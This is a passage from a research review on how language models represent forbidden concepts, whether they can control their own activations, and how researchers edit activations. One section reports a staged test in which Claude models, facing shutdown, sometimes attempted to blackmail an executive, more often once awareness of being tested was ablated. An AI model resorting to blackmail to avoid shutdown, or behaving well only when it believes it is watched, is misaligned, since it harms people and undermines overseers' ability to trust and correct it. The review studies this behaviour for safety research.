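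These explanations are compatible. A model has to read a ban before it can record it, and it needs some record of what a rule forbids to check its output against that rule.

### Naming France and avoiding France

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment of this kind, loosely based on a psychology test in which people either give a primed answer or deliberately give a different one. Psychologists take deliberate avoidance as a sign of conscious processing, because people can give a primed answer without being aware of what primed it.

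Each prompt implied a concept without naming it. For example, one sentence described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower, which implies France. The researchers asked Claude to name either the country the sentence described or a different country. They kept the 63 items that Claude handled well in both versions. On these, the probability of the implied answer was at least 85% when they asked for it and at most 15% when they asked for something else.

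They then ablated the J-lens vector for the implied concept, here "France", at one of two depths. Both depths are within what they call the workspace, the layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, where the words on the lens are readable and tend to persist from one token to the next.

| Where they removed "France" | When asked to name the country | When asked for a different country |
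|---|---|---|
| Early workspace (38–54% of the way through) | Almost no change | Probability of "France" rose about fivefold |
| Late workspace (75–92%) | Probability of "France" fell | Probability of "France" fell further below its already low level |

The late result is expected if these layers represent the word the model is about to write. The early result shows that Claude needed the early representation of France to avoid saying "France" but not to say it. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model uses this representation to suppress the word.

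Any disturbance might have had the same effect as removing the implied concept, because the researchers had selected items on which Claude rarely failed, and its failure rate had much more room to rise than to fall. As a control, they made a change of equal size using the vector of another concept from the same category, such as a different country. They report that this slightly increased "avoidance rates", by which they evidently mean failures to avoid, but significantly less than removing the implied concept did.

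Naming may have survived because the clues about croissants and the Louvre still led later layers to "France". The ablation removed a single direction from some of the layers, and most of what a model represents about a concept lies outside the J-space, so the model still had plenty of information from which to rebuild the word. If suppression has to start in the early workspace, it would miss a word that the model only rebuilds later. The published results don't test this explanation.

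Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired much of the study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues compare the early layers to the prefrontal cortex, which helps people and other primates hold back a strong automatic response. However, in memory experiments, the prefrontal cortex seems to do the suppressing, whereas this experiment removed the concept that the model had to suppress. A closer comparison might be the monitoring process in Wegner's ironic process theory, which has to search for the unwanted thought to notice it. A person who lost track of what to look for would also be worse at avoiding it.

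The experiment also differs from a typical prohibition in two ways. First, no prompt contained the word "France", so Claude can't have been responding to having read it, although the clues strongly hinted at it. Second, Claude was at real risk of giving the forbidden answer. When it copies a sentence about a painting, it is very unlikely to write "orange" by accident, so there is little to check. Checking therefore explains why Claude needs "France" in this experiment better than it explains why "orange" stays active in the copying task. It seems more likely that "orange" stays active as a record of the instruction, or simply because Claude has read the word.

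A useful next step would be to give Claude a prompt that asks for a travel article and says "Do not mention France", then remove its internal concept of France. Mentions of France should increase if Claude uses the concept to check its writing, and stay the same or fall if the concept is only left over from the prompt.

### Failure words

Gurnee and colleagues also told Claude not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying the sentence about the painting. The lens still showed "bridge", along with "damn". When they repeated this with the base model, the version of Claude before it was trained to be an assistant, the lens showed "Golden" and general words such as "thinking", but not "damn".

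They then tested 40 concepts (30 famous names and 10 common nouns). They counted a word as present if it ranked in the lens's top five at any token of the copied sentence.

| Word on the lens | Instruction | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word beginning with "fail" | Don't think about X | 17% | 93% |
| "Damn" | Don't think about X | 30% | 82% |
| Either of these | Think about X | 0% | 0% |

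Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as a trace of metacognition, meaning that the model represents something about its own thinking. They warn that this is more speculative than their other findings, because the words might be a response to the instruction instead of to the failure. They can't separate the two with their data, because suppression failed in nearly every trial and left almost no successes for comparison.

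Dehaene and colleagues had suggested testing whether the model detects its own errors, and they describe these words as something similar. They also say the words emerged after the model failed to suppress a concept, but the published results don't establish that order.

A more ordinary explanation lies in the training text. People who write about trying not to think of something usually describe failing, so a model trained on such text might associate the instruction with failure, whatever its own activations contain. This would explain why the words sometimes appeared in the base model too. Training as an assistant might then strengthen the association by making the model treat the instruction as addressed to itself.

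A related experiment included the kind of control that this one lacks. The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer for it, so that it chose the option it had previously rejected. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" appeared strongly on the lens. It was much weaker when they made Claude choose its preferred option or state a plain factual error. The post-trained model therefore seems to represent some conflicts with its own preferences. This makes it more plausible that the model could also represent a failed attempt at suppression, but it doesn't show that "damn" represents one.

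The same approach could work for failure words such as "damn". Researchers could use a phrasing that sometimes succeeds, such as calling the concept irrelevant, and check whether these words appear only in the trials where the concept does. They could also ablate the concept and see whether the words disappear too.

### Control or a record of the task?

The copying experiments raise a similar problem, because a model could represent an instruction about its thoughts without controlling them in any deeper sense. The commenter agastya made this argument in a discussion of the benchmark by Kowalski and colleagues.

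Suppose the prompt tells a model to think about bread at intensity 4 while it copies a sentence. The activation for bread might contain information about bread and about its relevance to the user's request. The model might store something like "bread is a side topic with requested strength 4" and use it while writing. If the prompt says to think about bread only at the end, the model could store that too and track its progress.

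To obey "Don't think about bread", a model plausibly has to retain something like "avoid bread". It could represent that instruction in a very different direction from the one it ordinarily uses for bread as a topic. A probe or the J-lens might then show that the ordinary representation is weak, even though the model still holds the information in another form.

The benchmark's team agreed that this was possible, but replied that storing such a representation broadly fit what they wanted to measure. They thought a model might have something like "think" and "think hard" operations but lack one that sets a concept to an exact level. They said that finding out would require more detailed tasks.

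agastya answered that it was then a stretch to call the test a measure of how well models control their activations. The results would also fit a weaker explanation, that different prompts produce different representations. The team didn't see a clear difference between the two. Models respond differently to instructions about their activations than to opposite or unrelated instructions, and some models can similarly rephrase their written reasoning on request, which the team regards as control over that reasoning. One could also require a model to use the ability unprompted, in pursuit of some other goal, but the team considers this a question about what models tend to do, not about what they can do.

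For requests to think about something, much of this disagreement is about what to call the ability, because a change in the activations that matches the request is real whether or not one calls it control. For prohibitions, the objection affects what the results mean. A score at baseline could mean that the concept is gone, or that the model represents it in a form the concept vector doesn't detect. The vector came from prompts of the form "Tell me about bread", which treat bread as a topic, so there is no particular reason to expect it to detect "avoid bread". The J-lens can't settle this either, because it doesn't show how the words on its list relate to each other.

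A probe trained on the prohibitions themselves could test the objection by trying to tell, from the copied tokens alone, whether the prompt had forbidden bread or denim. If it succeeded on new sentences while the ordinary vectors for bread and denim stayed at baseline, the concept would have changed form instead of disappearing. Kowalski and colleagues trained their probes on separate text about each concept, so their results don't answer this question.

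### Comparison with people

Ironic process theory gave five predictions for language models. One holds for some models, one has little support, and three remain essentially untested.

In the Claude models that Gurnee and colleagues tested, and in most of those that Lindsey tested, a forbidden concept is clearly more active than one the prompt doesn't name. In most open models, the difference is close to zero.

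Forbidden concepts appeared on the lens about as often as concepts the prompt merely named, so Claude's results don't support the claim that forbidding a concept makes it more active than naming it does. People without a mental load may obey a direct prohibition better than Claude does, because they usually report a suppressed thought less often than one they have merely heard about. Claude showed a comparable reduction only when the prompt called the concept irrelevant.

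There is little sign that models resist pressure in the way some psychologists think people do. If they did, a stronger ban should backfire more, but Peng and colleagues got almost the same results with and without threats.

**A demanding second task makes a forbidden concept more active.** No experiment discussed so far has measured this, because Kowalski and colleagues paired their polynomial problems only with requests to think about a concept. For 13 of the 30 concepts, the gap between the requested concept and the others clearly shrank as the problems became harder, but that doesn't show what would happen to a forbidden concept.

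Long distractor texts are a poor comparison for mental load, although Mann and colleagues treat them as a form of it. Someone who has to rehearse a nine-digit number has less attention left for suppressing a thought. A standard language model, however, passes each token through the same number of layers however much text comes before it. More text gives its attention heads more tokens to attend to, which might distract the model, but that is different from having less capacity left for suppression.

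**A forbidden concept returns more often after the prohibition ends.** ReboundBench keeps the ban in force throughout, so it doesn't test this. A proper test would forbid citrus fruits for part of a conversation, lift the ban without naming them again, and then ask for a story about anything. The ban could be lifted by saying that all earlier restrictions no longer apply, for example. The control conversation would mention citrus fruits equally often and at the same points, but never forbid them.

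The idea that having something else to think about reduces this later rebound can't be tested until someone has shown that the rebound exists. Holtzman and West's decoy words don't test this, because the models were still trying to keep the secret.

People and models are alike in one other way, which the theory didn't predict. People told not to think of a white bear tended to think of it again in the silence after a sentence, and in open models the remaining trace of a forbidden concept is strongest on punctuation and small words. But a comma isn't a pause for a model, because the model does the same amount of computation there as anywhere else.

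### Differences in mechanism

Models and people may behave alike for different reasons. The most important difference is that the prohibition remains in the model's prompt. A person has to remember what to avoid, whereas a model's attention heads can access the instruction again at every new token. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the model's workspace therefore doesn't have to carry information from one token to the next.

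Rana's experiments show this indirectly. He ran 250 questions with the ban, but replaced the activation at the answer position with one from a run without the ban. When he did this at any single layer up to layer 17, the forbidden word's probability barely changed, because later layers could still get the ban from the tokens that stated it. Replacing the activation at the last layer undid much of the suppression in cases where the ban had worked, raising the word's probability by 0.38 on average.

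The concept may therefore be active at a token because the model has just retrieved it, rather than kept it active since reading the prompt. People may do something slightly similar. According to some theories, the brain can store items in temporary changes to its synapses, without continuous activity, and reactivate them when needed. Gurnee and colleagues think models rely on such a strategy much more heavily and reliably than people do.

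Wegner's monitoring process is also supposed to run continuously, but Dehaene and colleagues note that a language model computes only in response to input. Any checking has to restart at each token and finish within a fixed number of layers.

Language models also have no known equivalent of the theory's split between effortful distraction and almost effortless monitoring. They seem able to hold more ideas at once than people can. Human working memory typically holds three or four items, whereas the J-space has about 25 active vectors. Dehaene and colleagues think 25 is an overestimate, because many of the words overlap in meaning, and put the number of coherent ideas at around six. Even so, a model may not need to drop a forbidden concept to make room for another one.

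Finally, a model's weights don't change during a conversation, so it can't form the lasting associations with distractions that Wegner and colleagues thought caused the rebound. Distractions could still act as reminders while they remain in the model's input, but not in a new conversation without that text.

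## Can a model control an internal state that the prompt does not name?

A few recent models can control such a state, but only slightly. In the strictest test so far, three of ten open models learned from repeated scores to shift their activations in a requested direction, and one of the three did so only when the prompt explained the scoring. The largest shift was about 2% of the range that ordinary sentences cover. Earlier experiments found bigger effects, but most of these probably came from models working out which sentences to write.

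When an instruction names a concept, a change in the model's activations is weak evidence of control, because the change may only reflect the word itself or a representation of the task. To rule this out, researchers need to ask for an internal state without describing it, and give the model only feedback on whether its activations are moving in the right direction.

### Neurofeedback in people

Neuroscientists have a method for this called neurofeedback, in which they measure a person's brain activity, convert it into a single number and show the person that number in real time. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) describes a version in which participants don't know what the number means. For example, a participant looks at a picture of a face next to a circle and tries to make the circle bigger. A classifier already trained to predict from brain activity how much someone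 likes a face sets the circle's size. The participant learns by trial and error, and the researchers then test whether the participant finds the face more attractive than before.

This kind of control can be very precise. As Baldelli and colleagues mention, people have learned to regulate the firing of a single neuron.

### Labels from a model's own activations

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted neurofeedback to language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They used short first-person descriptions of morally acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations over the tokens at one layer, which gave a single vector h. They then projected h onto a chosen direction w and turned the result into a label:

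label = 1 if w · h is at least the median for that direction, and 0 otherwise

The prompt showed the model up to 256 sentences with their labels. It described the label as a score of "the activation of your brain" but didn't reveal the direction. The model then did one of three tasks:

- **Reporting:** predict the label of a new sentence.
- **Control through chosen text:** write a new sentence that produces activations with a requested label.
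- **Control over fixed text:** produce activations with the requested label while processing a sentence that the researchers supplied.

One direction the researchers tested was a probe for whether a sentence described acceptable behaviour. The other seven were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. These ranged from the 1st to the 512th, and most had no clear meaning.

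The experiment covered seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The measure of control was Cohen's d between the projections when the model aimed for label 1 and those when it aimed for label 0. Control improved with more examples and was generally stronger in larger models and later layers. It was strongest along the morality direction, weaker along the early principal components and weakest along the late ones. Reporting followed a similar pattern, but was far less accurate than a classifier with full access to the activations.

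Models had much more control when they could choose the text. Llama 3.1 70B could then sometimes push its morality score beyond its usual range. With fixed text, the effects were much smaller, and close to zero in the early layers.

The researchers also measured how precisely a prompt affected its target direction:

precision = size of d on the target direction / average size of d across all directions

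Precision was above 1 for components up to the 32nd and below 1 for the 128th and 512th. They conclude that models can control a space of between 32 and 128 dimensions, out of the several thousand in an activation. Li and colleagues similarly found that models could monitor only a small subset of their activations.

The 32–128 estimate is rough because the researchers tested no components between the 32nd and the 128th, and because the threshold of 1 is somewhat arbitrary. Control also seems not to have been very selective even within this space, since prompts aimed at an early component usually moved it less than prompts aimed at other directions did.

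People may have an advantage in such experiments because human neurofeedback typically takes hours or days, long enough for lasting changes in the connections between neurons. A model that learns only from its prompt can't change in this way because its weights are fixed. Li and colleagues suggest that a closer comparison would use drugs to block those lasting changes in people.

### Could an outside observer guess the target?

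Aoki and colleagues object that these models may not have needed any access to their activations. Suppose most of the sentences with label 1 describe kind acts. A model could detect this pattern in the prompt and write another sentence about a kind act, as any reader could, and the words would then produce the right activations.

Using a fixed text doesn't fully solve this problem. A model asked to imitate label 1 may prepare to write something kind, and some of that plan may remain in its activations while it processes the supplied sentence. Its internal state would still change, but towards a target it had inferred from the examples.

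Aoki and colleagues therefore want a test that requires privileged access. In philosophy, this is the special way people know their own mental states. For example, you can tell that you are hungry without watching what you do, whereas other people have to infer it. For models, they define strict privileged access to a quantity by two conditions:

1. An observer who sees only the model's input and output can't reliably work out the quantity.
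2. The model can access it because its internal states encode it.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether Li and colleagues' labels met the first condition. They trained a classifier on the model's initial word vectors, before any layer had processed the sentence. It predicted the labels derived from the first principal component at least as well as the model did, so the text itself contained enough information to predict them.

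They then shuffled the moral labels before fitting the morality probe, which gave a direction unrelated to morality. The model's accuracy at predicting the new labels fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common one. The model had therefore probably relied on the meaning of the sentences in the original experiment. It may still have access to its activations, though, because an arbitrary direction may be too hard to learn from a few hundred examples.

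### A fixed sentence and a score

In their own experiment, Aoki and colleagues removed the labelled examples. They told the model to repeat one sentence and maximise a score, without explaining how they calculated it. On each of 50 turns, the model repeated the sentence and a probe on its activations produced a new score from 0 to 100. Since the sentence stayed the same, the model could not raise the score by choosing better words.

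The probes measured whether a sentence was positive, morally acceptable or true. Scores rose with the probe output in one condition, fell with it in a second, and were random in a third. If a model can control the state, its probe output should end up higher in the first condition than in the second.

The researchers tested four Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models at five layers each. They also asked the models to classify the sentence, for example as positive or negative, and checked whether the answers shifted in the same way as the probe's output. Of the 120 comparisons, 45 showed a significant effect in the right direction. But 24 of the 45 involved sentiment, and 19 came from one model, Qwen3-8B. In the middle layer, the sentiment score rose over time in all three conditions, including the one with random scores.

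Only 60 of the comparisons, half of the total, measured activations directly, and 24 of those were significant. In at least 11 others, the probe output clearly moved in the wrong direction (one-sided p > 0.99). A model with a general ability to control its activations shouldn't produce so many reversals.

All the effects were also below half a standard deviation. By contrast, when the prompt named a concept, every open model that Kowalski and colleagues tested could raise the concept's activation on request. The two experiments used different concepts and scores, so this comparison is loose, but it suggests that naming a concept makes it much easier to control.

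Telling the models that the score came from a probe on their activations didn't help, and the number of significant results fell to 38. The ICML abstract of *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that the models did not demonstrate control. The full paper concludes more cautiously that they did not demonstrate reliable control, which fits the results better.

Even the significant results may not show control. Seeing a score of 80 after every reply might make a model's activations more positive, simply because a high score is good news. If a sentence starts with a fairly high sentiment score, the model sees high numbers when positivity is rewarded and low numbers when negativity is rewarded. The sentiment scores in the two conditions could then diverge even if the model learned nothing about the probe. This might also explain why so many of the significant results involved sentiment.

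### Separate writers and subjects

Baldelli and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the activations the same way throughout and changing only whether they told the model to raise or lower the score. They used 42 scores, most of which they designed to be hard to guess from the text. For example, one measured how sharply the activations change direction from one token to the next.

The first experiment let models choose their own sentences, but separated the roles of writer and subject. The writer composed a sentence, and the researchers fed it to the subject as though the subject had written it. They calculated the score from the subject's activations and showed it to the writer. If models use privileged access to choose their sentences, they should do better when the same model fills both roles.

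None of the five models moved its own scores much more than it moved other models' scores. After 20 turns, Gemma 4 31B had moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. These are large effects, since 100 points separate the 1st and 99th percentiles of ordinary sentences. But both models moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so they had evidently learned from the feedback which sentences worked, even though the scores were meant to be hard to guess. The other three models moved their own scores by no more than a point, and two of them, Mistral Small 3.2 24B and Olmo 3.1 32B, had no effect on other models' scores either.

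A second experiment fixed the sentence, so that the model could affect the score only through how it processed the text. The researchers compared each session with matching sessions that showed random scores:

control = (final score when raising − score with random feedback) − (final score when lowering − score with random feedback)

For example, suppose a score ends at 53 when the model tries to raise it and at 50 when the model tries to lower it. With random feedback, it ends at 51 for both goals. Control is then (53 − 51) − (50 − 51) = 3 points. Effects that don't depend on the goal, such as those of a longer conversation, cancel out.

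| Model | Control after 30 turns, in points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.4 |
| Seven other models | Within 0.2 of zero |

The first three results are statistically significant and are better evidence of control than the earlier studies provide. Most of the scores have no obvious connection with success or failure, so a general change in the model's state would be about as likely to move them the wrong way as the right way. The two Qwen models showed the effect within a few turns, and it lasted. In Gemma, it appeared only near the end, and only when the prompt explained how the researchers calculated the score.

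Some doubt remains because random scores fluctuate more than real ones, and Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect the model differently depending on its goal. They also don't know how a number in the prompt changes the activations for an otherwise identical sentence.

A model may also lower a score without suppressing the concept. A low sentiment score, for instance, may mean that the model represents the sentence as negative. When the researchers took the score from safety monitors instead, no model learned to lower it.

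### Can models detect their own states?

A model that could detect a state in itself might learn more easily from a score, because it could identify which internal change had raised the score. Researchers disagree about whether models can do this. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) distinguish monitoring one's own processes from controlling them, and find no consensus on how to define or measure these abilities in models.

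Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested monitoring by changing a model's activations without changing the text. They used questions with false suggestions, such as that New York is the capital of France. For each question, they measured how strongly the model represented the true and false answers while it reasoned, and labelled each strength as low, medium or high. After seeing 30 labelled examples, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B predicted the labels for other questions with 42–54% accuracy, compared with 33% for random guessing.

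While the model read the question, the researchers then injected an activation that encoded the false answer. Gemma predicted "high" for that answer 47% of the time, up from 17%. Injecting an unrelated answer made little difference. Where the two sets of labels differed, each model also predicted its own labels better than the other's.

Singh and colleagues doubt that this shows monitoring. A classifier that saw only the initial word vectors for two of the names in a question predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. Injecting "New York" may also have much the same effect as putting the name in the prompt. The model's prediction would change because the input to its later layers had changed, without the model representing anything about its own state. Singh and colleagues require both privileged access and a representation of the model's own state for introspection.

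Researchers found a similar ambiguity when they asked models whether someone had tampered with the models' activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often detected an injected concept. But they also reported an injection when the prompt merely told them that they were obsessed with a concept, and they couldn't reliably distinguish the two cases when given the option. They may have detected only that something was unusual, without recognizing that their activations had been changed from outside.

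Whether a model represents its own states in this stronger sense matters less for control. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without representing that it is doing so. But none of these monitoring experiments involved asking a model to change its state, so they don't show that it can use what it detects.

Combining the two designs would test this. Researchers could have a model repeat a fixed sentence for a score and, on some turns, inject a vector that raises the score. They could then stop the injections and check whether the model's own activations move further in the vector's direction than they do after injections that did not raise the score.

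## Can researchers remove a concept by editing activations?

Researchers can delete any direction from a model's activations, and this sometimes changes what the model does. Deleting a whole concept is harder because most of it usually lies outside the deleted direction, and later layers can reconstruct it from what remains. Edits can also damage the model's other abilities. A plain instruction usually works better for keeping a concept out of a model's writing, except when a user tries to override the instruction.

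In the neurofeedback experiments, the models had to find their own way to change their activations. With an edit, the researcher changes the activations directly while the model runs, so it doesn't matter whether the model could have changed them itself.

### Four ways to edit an activation

In the formulas below, h is an activation and v is the direction of the unwanted concept. The last column continues the earlier example, where h is (4, 3) and v is (1, 0), so the projection of h onto v starts at 4.

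| Edit | New activation | Result for (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract a multiple of the vector | h − αv | (−2, 3) if α = 6 |
| Project out the vector (ablation) | h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v | (0, 3) |
| Swap it for another concept | h + V(σ(c) − c) | (3, 4) |
| Clamp a feature to the value a | h + (a − z)d | (1, 3) if a = 0 and z = 3 |

Subtraction removes the same amount from every activation, however strong the concept is. With α = 6, the activation (4, 3) overshoots to (−2, 3), and (0, 3), which has no trace of the concept, ends up at (−6, 3). An activation with a strongly negative score is an unusual input for the later layers, and its effects are hard to predict. The score doesn't mean that the concept is especially absent, because a reversed concept vector has no obvious meaning.

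Projection removes an activation's entire component along the concept's direction, so the score always ends at zero. This means negative scores are raised to zero, which may be undesirable. While learning a steering vector in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) avoid this by removing the projection only where it is positive.

A swap replaces the concept with another one at the same strength. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses this edit to turn "spider" into "ant". The edit exchanges the amounts of the two concepts' vectors in the activation. If the direction for "spider" is (1, 0) and the direction for "ant" is (0, 1), the activation (4, 3) contains 4 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and the swap gives (3, 4). Real J-lens vectors are not at right angles, so the researchers use a pseudoinverse to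 find the two amounts that together best fit the activation. The swap doesn't change the part of the activation that the two vectors can't account for.

Swapping one concept for another is easier to interpret than ablating a concept, because researchers can predict the specific new answer a swap should produce. A model that fails after an ablation may have lost the concept or may just be damaged, but damage alone is unlikely to produce the answer predicted for a swap, such as that an animal has six legs.

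Clamping uses a sparse autoencoder. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use the autoencoder to convert an activation into features, set one feature to a chosen value a, and rebuild the activation. They then add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that its errors don't affect the model. This changes the activation by (a − z)d, where z is the feature's original value and d is its direction.

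Setting a feature to zero can leave some of the activation along that feature's direction. The autoencoder uses one set of weights to measure the feature and another to write it back, so it may measure 3 where the projection is 4, and the edit then leaves 1 behind. It also treats a feature below a certain threshold as zero, in which case the edit changes nothing.

### Layers and tokens

An edit at one layer carries through to all later layers, but those layers can add the concept back. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features at a single layer of Gemma 2 9B, at every token, including the start-of-text token. Wu and colleagues also edited one layer at a time. Gurnee and colleagues usually edited a band of layers, which stops the model from restoring the same direction partway through.

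Which tokens a researcher edits matters because attention heads can copy information from the unedited ones. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French", they edited only the question's tokens, so the passage's tokens still represented it as Spanish. This may partly explain why the model kept writing in Spanish.

### Removing evaluation awareness from Claude

The best-known attempt to remove an unwanted concept targets evaluation awareness. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The test measures whether the model tries to blackmail the executive. Earlier Claude models sometimes did, according to Anthropic, but Sonnet 4.5 did not.

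The reason may be that the model had identified the scenario as not real. While the model was still reading the emails, the Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "fictional", along with words about the situation, such as "leverage" and "threat".

To test whether this affected its behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues listed 28 tokens that clearly referred to the scenario being artificial, such as "simulation", "mock" and "benchmark". Each had appeared among the lens's top 20 words somewhere in six versions of the prompt. They projected out the J-lens vectors for all 28 at every token position, in the layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. They ran each prompt 30 times with the edit and 30 times without it.

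| | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning says the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| The model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The edit very probably changed the model's behaviour. All 13 attempts occurred in the edited runs, and there would be about a 1 in 10,000 chance of this if the edit had made no difference. That figure overstates the certainty a little, because the runs come from just six prompts. In the example transcripts, the edited model treats the shutdown as a real threat.

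Something besides evaluation awareness also kept the model from blackmail. In 167 of the 180 edited runs it still made no attempt, usually because it reasoned that blackmail is wrong whatever its own situation. Anthropic therefore concludes only that the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on evaluation awareness.

Another possible explanation is that the edit only stopped the model from writing that the scenario was fake, since J-lens vectors make a model more likely to write certain words. A model that has just written "this is clearly a test of my ethics" tends to continue in a way that fits that statement, so blocking the sentence could change the model's decision without removing its belief that the scenario is fake. Researchers could test this by preventing the model from writing the 28 tokens while leaving its activations unchanged.

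Two details count against this explanation. In about 52 runs without the edit, the model did not say that the scenario was a test, and it didn't attempt blackmail in any of them. If blackmail had been as common in those runs as it was after the edit, there would have been only about a 2% chance of seeing no attempts. Also, "test" was not among the 28 tokens, although "testing" was, and the two vectors are probably similar.

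The drop from 71% to 3% is a change in what the model wrote. It is less clear that the model no longer represented the scenario as a test. The researchers had set the activations' projections onto the 28 vectors to zero, so checking again with the same vectors would not show whether the representation was gone. A separate probe for evaluation awareness, applied to the edited activations, would be better evidence.

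The removed directions may also have had other uses. In another of the researchers' examples, "fake" appeared on the lens while Opus 4.5 was reading fabricated search results. Removing the "fake" direction from Sonnet may have made the model less suspicious in general, not just less aware of being tested. The experiment compared the edit only with no edit, so it doesn't show what removing 28 other active directions would do.

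### Why the concept can survive

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) points out that if a single direction controls a behaviour, adding it should produce the behaviour and projecting it out should suppress it. But a direction that produces a behaviour when added can still fail to suppress it when projected out. For example, adding a vector for aquariums may make a model write about them, but projecting it out may leave other directions along which the model also represents aquariums.

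Removing J-lens vectors leaves most of a typical concept vector in place. The J-space part accounts for only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance, so removing all of it would leave a vector with about 97% of the original length (√0.935 ≈ 0.97). Removing the J-lens vector for one word would usually take away even less.

Some concepts are barely represented along the vector for their own name. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model for facts about countries, months, animals and numbers, and edited its activations to swap the item in the question for another of the same kind. The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit. Countries, which had the strongest J-lens scores before the edit, were the easiest to swap, while number words had the weakest scores and were among the hardest. An ablation would presumably have the same problem, since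 it can't remove what isn't along the chosen vector.

Later layers can also derive the concept again. The evidence comes from questions with an unstated step, like the one about the animal that spins webs. To build a probe for each unstated concept, such as China, the researchers averaged the model's activations over several prompts that hinted at it in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split each probe into a J-space part, with 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Then they swapped one of the two parts for the matching part of another concept's probe.

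| What they swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-space part | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space clamped | 6% |

For the last row, they held the relevant J-lens scores at their values from an unedited run, so that later layers couldn't write the new concept into the J-space. The effect of the remainder fell from 28% to 6%, so most of it had come from later layers using the remainder to write the new concept's words into the J-space, where the model used them to work out the answer.

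The same thing could undo an ablation. If a researcher removes "China" from the J-space at one layer, a later layer may use the remainder to bring the word back. Removing the word at every later layer, as in the blackmail test, prevents this for the words on the list, but the model can still use other words or use the concept without the J-space. However, the experiment involved inserting a concept rather than removing one, so it shows that later layers can use the remainder this way but not how often this would undo an ablation.

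How much of a behavior survives the removal of a related concept seems to depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles, which made it more honest in two tests. They then tried to undo the improvement by removing the J-lens vectors for ethics-related words. In a test about fabricated software bugs, this raised the trained model's dishonesty score from 0.07 to 0.22, close to the untrained model's 0.25. In a test with deceptive role-plays, it raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 and the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so most of the difference between the two models remained after the edit.

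Researchers could check whether a concept survives an edit by training a new probe on the edited activations. If the new probe still distinguishes prompts with the concept from prompts without it, the edit has removed only one representation of the concept.

### Models that recover from steering

A model can sometimes get back on track while researchers are still editing its activations. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 questions, such as how to calculate probabilities. They pushed each model off topic by adding the direction of an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature at every token of its answer, with the strength set so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. Another language model scored the answers and looked for places where they openly started again.

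In one example, researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B towards the concept of body positions while it explained probability. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation with a stray reference to a law of optics. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75.

Steered models rarely restarted an answer and improved it. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved in 3.8%, while the four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. Llama 3.3 70B was the only large model in the test, so either its size or its training may explain the difference. The count leaves out models that drifted back to the topic without saying so.

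The model seems able to notice off-topic text just by reading it, without access to the edited activations. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering, as though it had written them itself. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its corrections worked. In the same comparison, the steered model restarted in 2–3% of cases and about 50% of its corrections worked, so steering makes corrections rarer and less successful.

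It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. On a separate scale, the steered model's writing scored 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 when it continued from an on-topic passage, and 54.5 when it continued from its own correction. On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5. The rest might come from internal resistance to the steering, or the model's own correction might be more helpful context than a generic passage. The comparison included only successful corrections, which probably raised the last score.

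The researchers found features that contribute to the corrections. When they clamped 26 of them to zero, the share of answers that improved fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Clamping random features did not lower the share. Prompting the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic had a much larger effect, raising the share to 14.8%.

All this concerns concepts that researchers have added. When they remove a concept instead, the model's own text may contain nothing odd for it to react to, so it might recover less often. But the prompt usually still contains the clues that led the model to the concept. In the blackmail test, for instance, the emails were still contrived. Researchers could measure recovery there by checking whether the model's suspicion returns later in a long answer, in words that they had not removed.

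McKenzie and colleagues point out that recovery could protect a model against people who tamper with its activations, but could also interfere with edits meant to make the model safer.

### What an edit costs

Gurnee and colleagues tested how much Claude Sonnet 4.5 depends on its J-space by deleting the most active part of it. At each token, they projected out the ten strongest J-lens vectors across a band of layers. They left in the vectors for words the model was likely to write next, so the edit would mainly affect internal reasoning. The "heavy" version covered the widest range of layers.

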